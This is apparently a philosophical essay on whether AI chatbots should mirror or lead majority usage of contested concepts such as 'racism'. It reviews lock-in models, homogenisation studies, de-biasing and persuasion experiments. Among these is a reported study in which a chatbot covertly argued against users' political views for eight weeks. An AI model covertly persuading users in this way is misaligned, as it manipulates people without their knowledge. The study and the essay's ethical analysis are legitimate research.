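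On this definition, a group's size doesn't matter. An answer that delights 70 percent of people and infuriates the rest is less neutral than one both groups find acceptable. The researchers mention that someone might prefer approval proportional to each side's size, which would bring neutrality closer to mirroring. Choosing between equal and proportional approval is a further value judgement.

The study tested answers to policy questions but did not examine which concepts those answers relied on. Two sides can also approve of an answer that wrongs somebody else. In 1800, English voters on opposing sides might have been equally happy with an answer that assumed a husband could not rape his wife.

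### An older charge of conservatism

Philosophers argued about the neutrality of common usage long before chatbots. In the mid-twentieth century, J. L. Austin, Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and others worked on philosophical problems by studying closely how people ordinarily use words, an approach that became known as ordinary language philosophy.

Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, attacked ordinary language philosophy in *Words and Things* (1959). Uschanov (2001) thinks the book is very bad but gives a full account of its argument in *The Strange Death of Ordinary Language Philosophy*. Gellner accused ordinary language philosophers of inferring how people should speak from how they do speak, and of spending their time showing that criticisms of accepted habits were mistaken. He thought this made them "conservative in a general, unspecific way", whatever their party politics.

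Marcuse (1964) made a similar charge in *One-Dimensional Man*, but one more directly about neutrality. He believed that society had purged everyday language of the means to express opposition to it. He argued that philosophers who accepted this language as they found it, and dismissed whatever it could not express, affirmed the existing order "in spite of the rigidly neutral approach" they took. Marcuse wanted to protect people's ability to think and speak in terms outside common usage. In *Philosophy Again*, a review of Gellner's book in the *New Left Review*, Falck held that academic philosophers had made a disguised moral choice when they turned from moral and political theory towards logic.

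Defenders of ordinary language philosophy had good replies. Austin had written that ordinary language is only the first word, not the last, because superstition and error find their way into it and people can improve on it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whom Uschanov quotes, observed that people can use the same language to state common beliefs and to deny them.

Lyas (1982), in *Herbert Marcuse's Criticism of "Linguistic" Philosophy*, adds that social critics depend on shared meanings as much as anyone. Marcuse could not have told his readers that their society was bad because it lacked oppression, since they would not have understood him. Lyas also accuses Marcuse of confusing the claim that language is all right as it is with the claim that society is all right as it is. Wittgenstein made the claim about language, but he also wrote of "the darkness of this time".

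These replies work better for philosophers than for a model that mirrors majority usage, because Austin thought people could start from ordinary usage and then go beyond it, while the model keeps to ordinary usage until most people have changed how they use a word.

Pitkin's reply works when people who disagree use their words in the same way. They can each say whether they think the lending rule is fair or unfair. But when people disagree about what "racist" applies to, a model that mirrors majority usage will contradict a woman who calls the rule racist, even if it agrees with every fact she mentions.

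A philosopher who reports that most people use "racism" to mean prejudice leaves usage roughly as it was. But a model that mirrors this usage is using the word itself, and each use adds an example that people will read and that later models may learn from.

### How 70 percent can become 100 percent

Suppose 70 percent of uses of "racism" in a country's writing follow the narrower, individual concept, and 30 percent follow the structural concept. A model that always picks the more common use would follow the individual concept 100 percent of the time.

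Now suppose that this model writes a fifth of the next generation's text, and that people write the rest, using the two concepts in the proportions they have been reading. The structural share falls to four fifths of 30 percent, or 24 percent, and then to 19.2 percent in the following round. After *n* rounds the share is 30 × 0.8ⁿ percent, so it is about 10 percent after five rounds and below 1 percent after sixteen.

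The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the model still picks the more common use, but people keep their own habits whatever they read. In the other, the model uses each concept as often as it appears in the training text.

| Round | Commoner use, people copy what they read | Commoner use, people keep their habits | Both uses in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
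| 1 | 24% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 24% | 30% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 24% | 30% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 24% | 30% |

If people ignore the model's usage, the minority use drops once and then stays level. The long decline happens only if people copy what they read, so how much they imitate AI text matters more than how much AI text there is.

The example also shows that picking the more common use favours whichever concept is ahead, whether or not it is the traditional one. If 51 percent of uses had been structural, the same process would have eliminated the individual concept. When the split is close, a small measurement error could therefore decide which concept disappears.

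A model that uses both concepts in proportion avoids this, but it can hold back a change already under way. Suppose the structural concept's share of what people write has risen from 30 to 50 percent since the developer collected its data. If the model writes a fifth of new text and still uses the structural concept 30 percent of the time, the share in all new text is 46 percent instead of 50. Whether this is neutral again depends on the baseline, because the model preserves the proportions in the older data but makes current usage look closer to them than it is.

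### From frozen values to feedback

Early critics of language models worried mainly about old data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that social movements deliberately change language. They warned of "value-lock", which later writers usually call value lock-in, where technology that relies on a language model entrenches older, less inclusive ways of understanding people by continuing to reproduce them.

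In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described how models can perpetuate norms that exclude people. One of their examples is a model that always defines a family as a father, a mother and a child, which burdens everyone whose family is different. They attributed such risks largely to developers' choice of training text.

Developers now replace their models far more often, so a model's data need not be very old. But a newer model may have learned from people whom earlier models influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) claim that this feedback will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs and hold them with great confidence.

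Their argument begins with a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. Each person takes a series of imperfect measurements and tells the adviser her current opinion. The adviser combines everyone's opinions with its own measurements and announces the result. Each person then adjusts her opinion, treating the announcement as independent evidence. But the announcement is partly based on her own earlier opinion, so she counts the same measurements twice and becomes too confident. She reports her new opinion to the adviser, which passes the excess confidence on to everyone else.

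What happens next depends on how far they trust one another. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. If the group has N members including the adviser, the adviser trusts each person by λ₁, and each person trusts the adviser by λ₂, then the critical condition is:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

When this holds, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group is certain never to reach the true depth. Otherwise, the group is certain to reach it eventually. For 100 people and an adviser, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cause lock-in. But people may trust an adviser less when it speaks for a larger group, and they can check facts in other ways, which the model leaves out.

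The result applies only partly to contested words, because measurement can settle how deep a lake is but not whether "racism" ought to cover the lending rule. A speaker can still make the same mistake about how other people talk. For example, she might take a chatbot's use of the individual concept as new evidence of common usage, when the chatbot may only be repeating how people like her talk.

### The simulation and the chat records

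Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 artificial people, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the artificial people then updated their opinions. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

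On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In one case they began in two clusters, with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Nobody had told the authority to side with the majority, so a model may not need an explicit rule like the one in the 70/30 example to wipe out a minority view. However, the simulation may mainly show how GPT-4.1-Nano behaves when it is told to consult an authority repeatedly. The artificial people had no friends, newspapers or experiences that could have moved their opinions the other way.

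The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity by picking random pairs of concepts and finding the smallest branch that contained both, which is small if everyone is writing about nearly the same thing. They focused mainly on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

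Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, as it might if each version had learned from people influenced by the one before. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

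This is early evidence, as Qiu and colleagues say. They are not sure why the drops occurred, and something else could have changed at about the same time. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. Their data also cannot show whether a minority concept is becoming less common, because the data record which subjects people raise, not how people apply a word. Two users who ask about racism would look the same in the data even if one meant prejudice and the other meant the bank's rule.

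### Narrower language

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, reviewed a wider range of research and reached a similar conclusion. They trace the problem to how models learn. A model that predicts the next piece of text produces likely continuations more often than unusual ones, and further training on human ratings tends to reduce variety again. Sampling words more randomly doesn't fully restore the lost variety.

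In one study, college application essays written by models varied less than students' own essays and sounded most like those of affluent applicants. Other studies found that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become more uniform, apparently because people use these tools. Voice assistants have led some people to soften their accents.

Sourati and colleagues argue that this language is moving towards the habits of English speakers, people in richer countries and the better-off, rather than towards a neutral centre. These groups wrote a disproportionate share of the training text. If Sourati and colleagues are right, a developer that does nothing about contested words will not even mirror the majority of its users.

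Most of this research concerns style. A student's essay may lose its local turns of phrase while she still means the same thing by "racism" as before. The review gives reason to expect models to favour common uses of a word over rare ones, but it does not show that people's concepts are converging.

### Concepts that models change

Wang (2026) argued in a conference talk that models can change existing concepts as well as reproduce them. Wang claims that certain machine learning models construct their own social concepts when they make predictions, and that these differ from people's concepts because developing a model involves unavoidable trade-offs. The new concepts can then replace the old ones and change how people think of themselves, which is why Wang calls AI models conceptual engineers.

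For example, a bank might train a model to predict which applicants are "reliable". When people call a friend reliable, they mean that she keeps her promises. The model's designers need something they can count, so they have it predict missed payments, and it classifies a nurse who paid late during a divorce as unreliable. If landlords and employers start using the score, "reliable" may gradually come to mean "unlikely to miss payments", and the nurse may come to think of herself as unreliable.

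Nobody in this example sets out to revise a concept, so it differs from conceptual engineering in the usual sense. This is also easier to picture with a model that sorts people into categories than with a chatbot that uses words in conversation. But a chatbot also has to apply words to cases its training text does not cover, and it may not apply them as people would. If so, a developer who intends to mirror the majority could end up spreading a concept that no group of people ever held.

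### If nobody chose the result

Someone could accept that mirroring has unequal effects and still think it the fairest default, because a company that leads decides which concept is better and passes that decision on to everyone who uses its product. The structural concept may lose ground under mirroring, but not because the company judged it worse.

Queloz and Bieber don't discuss AI systems, but they fear abuse of power more than bad concepts, which gives this defence some support. On their view, people should worry less when a concept fades through millions of separate habits than when an executive decides to remove it. Patten also accepts that unequal results do not prove unfairness, as with the cricketers who cannot raise a team.

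But a developer cannot simply copy the majority without making several choices:

- **Whom to copy.** Suppose, in another invented example, that 70 percent of a country's adults use the individual concept of racism but 55 percent of the people who wrote the training text use the structural one. A model that always follows the commoner use will give opposite answers depending on which group the developer picks.
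- **Which period to copy.** If usage is changing, text from the last two years may have a different majority from text of the last twenty.
- **How to count.** Many people call both prejudice and rules like the bank's racist. If the developer counts them as users of the structural concept, that concept may win, and if it puts them in a group of their own, it may lose.
- **Whether the commonest use takes everything.** The developer can have the model always follow the commoner use or follow each use in proportion.

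A developer that has seen the figures knows which concept each of these choices will favour, so it can no longer say that nobody chose the result. It can still claim that it chose for reasons unconnected with the result, for instance that it copies the usage of the country's adults because they are the ones who will read the answers. That would satisfy neutrality of justification, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of its reasons.

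This matters because a company could lead while claiming to mirror. If its managers wanted the structural concept to spread, they could pick a population that already uses it and say the model merely reflects how people speak. They could promote the individual concept in the same way by picking a different population. Queloz and Bieber observe that the most effective ways of controlling people's concepts tend to be the ones that escape scrutiny. Few users would ask which population a chatbot copies, but they could at least object to an open policy of leading.

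The defence also assumes that nobody chose the usage that the developer copies, which is sometimes false. Nazi propagandists, for example, narrowed the concept of heroism, and the young Germans whom Klemperer met after the war still used it in that narrow sense. A model that mirrored their usage would have helped to spread the propagandists' concept, even if its developer didn't intend to.

For some words, a manager could not change a chatbot's answer by choosing which population it mirrors. If chatbots had existed in England in 1950, developers might well have found that most people in every group they could copy thought a husband could not rape his wife. A wife who asked whether her husband had raped her would then have been told that he had not, whichever group the chatbot mirrored. Patten's account offers a reason not to mirror in such a case. He bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity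 to pursue their own idea of a good life, and so holds that the state owes no neutrality to views that deny this opportunity to others. A concept of rape that gave a wife no right to refuse her husband seems to deny her that opportunity.

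## Should an AI system mirror majority usage or lead it?

A chatbot that told the wife in 1950 that her husband had raped her would have been using "rape" in a way that most people around her rejected. Her case is the best one for leading majority usage, because the majority's concept did her serious harm and hardly anyone in England now wants it back. If chatbots should always mirror majority usage, this one should have kept telling wives that their husbands had not raped them until most people changed their minds.

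Leading majority usage is easy to defend by citing a reform that succeeded, but a developer has to choose a concept without knowing how people will judge it forty years later. Many reformers in 1950 were sure of ideas that have since been abandoned without regret.

### De-biasing as conceptual engineering

Defenders of leading can also say that developers already do something like it when they de-bias their models, for example by trying to stop them from linking nurses with women or Muslims with violence. Rudolph and colleagues argue that de-biasing is a tool for conceptual engineering. A developer has to find out which associations people's concepts carry, decide which would be better, and change the model's answers in the hope that people's thinking will change too.

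One early technique swapped "he" and "she" in the training text to break the link between a word such as "nurse" and one gender. Most developers now address such links in post-training. People rank the model's answers using written rules, such as a ban on stereotypes, and a second model is trained to imitate those rankings. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Someone still has to decide which groups and associations the rules should cover.

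That decision is hard because people count quite different things as bias:

- **A false generalisation.** About 85 percent of American nurses are women, so a model that linked the word with women 95 percent of the time would be inaccurate.
- **A true generalisation that depends on how society now works.** A model that hit 85 percent exactly would still reflect who feels welcome in nursing, and that could change.
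- **A true generalisation that is unfair to a particular person.** Women are shorter than men on average, but a coach who turns Jan away for that reason, without watching her play basketball, has treated her unfairly.

A ban on stereotypes can cover all of these, because raters don't have to ask whether a generalisation is true. Rudolph and colleagues take no position on whether developers should remove every kind.

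Correcting the model's figure from 95 percent to 85 only makes it more accurate. Lowering it from 85 to 50, to encourage men to become nurses, requires a view about what society should be like, and that is much closer to leading. So developers' removal of some bias doesn't show that they all lead already, or that they are entitled to. "Racism" has no equivalent of the 85 percent, because a developer can't determine by counting cases of racism whether the bank's lending rule is one of them.

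A developer could also leave an association alone and have the chatbot explain it. Rudolph and colleagues discuss the philosopher Neufeld's proposal that reformers should often try to change people's beliefs about causes. People who want to help pit bulls, for example, could argue that bad owners make the dogs aggressive, instead of trying to break the association between pit bulls and aggression. A chatbot that explains why most nurses are women does something similar, and users can check whether the explanation is true.

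Rudolph and colleagues like de-biasing partly because of its scale. Reformers usually struggle to get a revised concept adopted, but a popular model can show a new use of a word to all its users at once. Rudolph and colleagues add that changing a model's answers does not by itself change anyone's concepts, so reformers shouldn't count that change alone as success.

### Learning the direction of moral change

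A developer that leads by its own judgement may judge badly. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that models could learn from history how moral beliefs change. They want to prevent value lock-in, and they think that training models on people's current preferences makes lock-in more likely.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and trained language models on each century's writing to stand in for the people of the time. Answers to several thousand questions placed each model on 19 dimensions of value. The researchers then set three tasks:

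- **Follow:** keep an AI system's values close to people's values as the centuries pass. This resembles mirroring.
- **Predict:** bring the system's values close to those of later centuries. This resembles leading.
- **Coevolve:** do the same when the stand-ins for people also learn from the system's answers. The score depends on how close the stand-ins come to later values.

Qiu and colleagues say that merely following current values tends to reinforce the status quo. But in their tests, methods that projected past trends forward did not clearly beat methods that adjusted to each century in turn. A method that only followed scored best on the prediction task, and the simplest kind of projection did not come first on any task. The researchers call these results exploratory. Nearly all their documents are in English, and the language models that stand in for each century's values seem to reflect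 historical trends poorly.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their scores for prediction and coevolution count closeness to later centuries as success, which treats whatever came later as better. Someone who read English law books in 1822 and projected the trend would have expected Hale's rule about husbands to become even more firmly accepted. That forecast would have been right for well over a century, and a chatbot that acted on it would have led in the wrong direction. Even if most people will use the structural concept of racism in 2050, that doesn't prove they should, and chatbots that act on the forecast may help make it come true.

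Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, offer a different reason to depart from the majority. They argue that developers should train models to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, even if many users would prefer something else. For example, people in rich countries tend to underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and a chatbot should not copy the mistake. The argument is persuasive about facts, which a developer can check, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should mean by "racist". Kazeev and Phan let language and conventions vary between users.

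Kazeev and Phan's condition of honesty matters more for contested words. They reject deceiving users for the users' own good as firmly as they reject flattering them. If a chatbot calls the lending rule racist and the user takes the word to mean prejudice, she may wrongly believe that somebody at the bank dislikes Black people. By Kazeev and Phan's standard, a chatbot that leads would have to make clear which concept it is using. So would one that mirrors, because a user with the structural concept could take "not racist" to mean that the rule does Black applicants no particular harm.

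### The next person to hold the power

A few companies' AI models now answer questions from more than a billion people. In post-training, a company can change how its model uses a word in every conversation, without passing a law, winning an argument or telling anyone. Schools and dictionaries have never been able to change usage that quickly. Queloz and Bieber oppose any standing power over people's concepts because its next holder may be worse than its first, and a company that leads usage comes fairly close to holding such a power. Rudolph and colleagues share this worry, citing Queloz and Bieber's argument and adding that few institutions can afford to train the best models.

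Suppose a company spends five years teaching its model to use "racism" in the structural sense, and its users get used to having a chatbot settle such questions. Then the company changes hands, or a government with a large contract asks for a different definition. Whoever now chooses the definition inherits the staff, the methods and the users' trust, and can use them to promote another concept.

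Someone who thinks AI should lead usage can reply that a chatbot, unlike a government imposing new concepts, can't fine anyone, and that people can argue with it, ignore it or switch to a competitor. A company whose chatbot mirrors majority usage also has the same technical power to change it, because that power comes with the ability to train a model.

This reply is right about where the power comes from, but a company's policy affects how easily outsiders can spot abuse. If a company promises to explain both concepts of racism whenever someone asks, a journalist can quickly test the promise. A promise to use the better concept is nearly impossible to check, since the company can present any change as an improvement. A promise to mirror majority usage is between the two in difficulty, because the company still chooses whose usage to copy.

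### Linguistic value capture

The philosopher Paolo Monti raises a further objection, about people's ability to work out their own values. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), he starts from Habermas's ideal of rational discussion and argues that chatbots can't take part in such a discussion as equals, because they have no life in common with the people they talk to and can't revise the rules they run on. If a developer bans a word, a chatbot can perhaps repeat the arguments against the ban, but it can't lift the ban. Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines" because they produce fluent speech without being partners in a discussion.

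People talk to chatbots while deciding what they want and what they admire. Monti draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people make these decisions using a shared vocabulary of praise and blame, and come to understand themselves partly through it. If chatbots fill public discussion with particular terms, people may find it harder to say anything else.

Monti describes the danger with C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, which has three conditions:

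1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. She is in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of a value.
3. That version, unmodified, takes over her reasoning in that part of her life.

For example, a student who loves history may end up caring only about her grades. Monti thinks chatbots can also capture values, through language, and less crudely than grades do because they adapt to each conversation. A woman who can't say what bothers her about the bank might discuss it with a chatbot for months. If it always describes her trouble as racism, or always as bad luck in a fair market, she may stop looking for a description of her own.

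Monti adds that this could be a form of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Developers don't answer to the public for the words their models use. Monti regards their filtering of certain political opinions or styles of expression as an act of domination because the people affected have no say.

One possible reply in defense of leading is that Monti's objection applies to mirroring too. Pettit's definition concerns a capacity, so a company that could change everyone's vocabulary has power over them even while it copies the majority. Monti objects to unaccountable developers, and the remedy would be to let the public see and challenge their choices. I think this reply succeeds, but a public with real influence might tell the company to stop leading.

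The defender can also promise that the chatbot will explain its wording. Monti accepts that this at least treats the user as someone who is owed reasons, though he doesn't think it makes the chatbot an equal partner. People can't argue with a book either, and books have helped many of them form their values. But a book's readers all get the same text and can discuss it with each other, while most conversations with chatbots are private.

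Finally, value capture occurs only if the machine's version takes over someone's reasoning. Monti argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

### How far chatbots move opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early model, which suggested sentences for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with an assistant that favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

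That survey came straight after the writing, so it didn't measure lasting change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a longer test with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

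Open persuasion can be powerful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that models changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. A likely reason, given by Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

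A chatbot that quietly uses a revised concept is more like the covert one. If it has a similarly small effect, Monti's fears look exaggerated, and so do the hopes of reformers who want to use chatbots to spread their concepts. Still, an effect of 1 percentage point across a billion people would amount to ten million people.

These experiments measured opinions, though, and people can change an opinion without changing a concept. A man might come to oppose the lending rule and still use "racist" only for prejudice. His neighbour might adopt the structural concept and agree that the rule is racist, but still support it because small loans lose money. A survey of support for the rule would detect only the man's change. Concepts might spread more easily than opinions, because people pick up words without noticing anything to resist, or less easily, because people hear everyone else use the words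 in the old way every day.

Research on vocabulary has a similar gap. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. Words that chatbots overuse became moderately more common after 2022, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. "Surpass", for instance, rose from about 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. The researchers don't know whether chatbots caused this. People who say "surpass" more often also presumably still mean the same thing by it.

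Developers have to choose a policy without knowing how much it will affect people's concepts. No one has yet randomly assigned people to chatbots that use different concepts of racism and checked months later how those people classify new cases.

### One question, five answers

Suppose again that most people use the individual concept, and someone asks a chatbot whether the bank's lending rule is racist. The chatbot could follow any of five policies.

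| Policy | Answer | What it gains | Whom it disadvantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the majority concept | No, though it may be unfair | Most users understand it at once | People who call the rule racist because of its effects |
| Use the revised concept | Yes, because of its effects | It draws attention to a harm that nobody intended | People who hear an accusation of prejudice, including the officer who wrote the rule |
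| Name both concepts and who uses each | It depends on which concept you mean | Users learn why people disagree | People who need a short answer or want the chatbot to back them |
| Use the concept already in the conversation | Yes to some users, no to others | It helps people pursue their own purposes | People outside the conversation, whose concept never comes up |
| Describe the facts without the word | The rule excludes Black applicants more often, and nobody meant it to | Both sides can accept every sentence | People for whom the word itself matters |

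Of the five, only using the majority concept meets the demand that concepts match majority usage, and only for the population the developer picked. None meets the demand for a vote, since nobody has held one. Although an answer from a company is not itself a discussion, naming both concepts helps open discussion most, because it gives people what they need to argue with each other.

The rule against enforcement is easier to satisfy, because a chatbot punishes nobody. But the rule also requires reformers to spread a concept only by persuasion. A chatbot that uses the revised concept meets this requirement if it says it is doing so and gives its reasons. If it just answers "yes", it relies on users not noticing that the concept has changed.

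Using the concept already in play in the conversation works well for many tasks. A mother who wants help with a letter about "this racist rule" should get a letter in her terms, and a manager who wants to know whom to discipline for racism should hear that nobody at the bank showed any prejudice. This policy causes trouble if the two meet and each reports that the chatbot agreed with them, though a clause in each answer identifying the concept used would prevent most of that trouble. The policy also gives no guidance when a user asks the question without any context that indicates which concept they mean.

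For a direct question, then, the best default is to name both concepts. A chatbot could say in one sentence that nobody at the bank intended to exclude Black applicants but the rule does exclude them more often, that many people reserve "racist" for prejudice, and that others apply it to rules with this effect. Saying how many people use the word each way is harder, because it takes survey evidence that developers mostly don't have. When the word only comes up in passing, as in a short history of the bank, describing the facts is usually enough.

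### Settled reforms, live disputes and expert fields

A chatbot should not handle every word this way. If a woman in England asks today whether a husband can rape his wife, the chatbot should say yes, without offering Hale's view as an alternative.

Majority agreement can't be the whole reason for an AI system to use the present concept of rape, which includes rape within marriage, because in 1950 the majority accepted a concept that exempted husbands. A better test is whether the people a concept affects most have had a fair chance to contest it. The present concept passes because wives and husbands can both vote and speak, and anyone who wants the exemption back is free to campaign for it, though almost nobody does. The old concept fails because wives had not had a fair chance to contest it.

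A developer in 1950 could have misapplied this test. Women had voted on equal terms for 22 years and the exemption was still there, so it might have looked settled. A chatbot that routinely reported serious dissent would have helped the wife. Rudolph and colleagues note that activists had been arguing since the nineteenth century for a concept of rape that included husbands. The chatbot could have told her that the law did not treat what he had done as rape, that some people thought it should, and that she might be able to accuse him of assault. That answer would have been accurate without requiring the developer to foresee the change in 1991. It would also suit a wife today in a country that still has the exemption.

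The meanings of "racism" and "woman" are still disputed, so the default of naming both concepts fits when someone asks what either word covers. It fits less well when a request concerns a particular person. If Betty wants a birthday card for her hairdresser, Angeline, the chatbot can address Angeline by name and leave out theories of gender. If Angeline describes herself as a woman while asking for help with a job application, a paragraph on rival concepts would be insulting and useless. The chatbot can call her a woman without deciding what anyone else should mean by the word.

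Some fields have an authority to follow. A doctor filling in a record needs the disease names in the World Health Organization's classification, and a lawyer asking whether the lending rule breaks discrimination law needs that law's definition, whatever the chatbot would say about "racist". Following an authority is safest when the authority meets Queloz and Bieber's checks on scope, openness and accountability. The secret American memo on torture failed the openness check, so a chatbot that learned of it should have presented its definition of torture as the definition used by certain officials.

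A student writing a sociology essay probably wants "racism" used in its structural sense, with a note that others use the word differently. But sociologists can't decide what the word means for the bank's customers.

Somebody still has to decide which words have settled meanings, and a developer can also lead usage through that decision. It could treat the dispute over the meaning of "racism" as settled in favor of either side and have its model stop mentioning the other. Publishing the list of words it treats as settled, with reasons, would at least let people who disagree find out and object.
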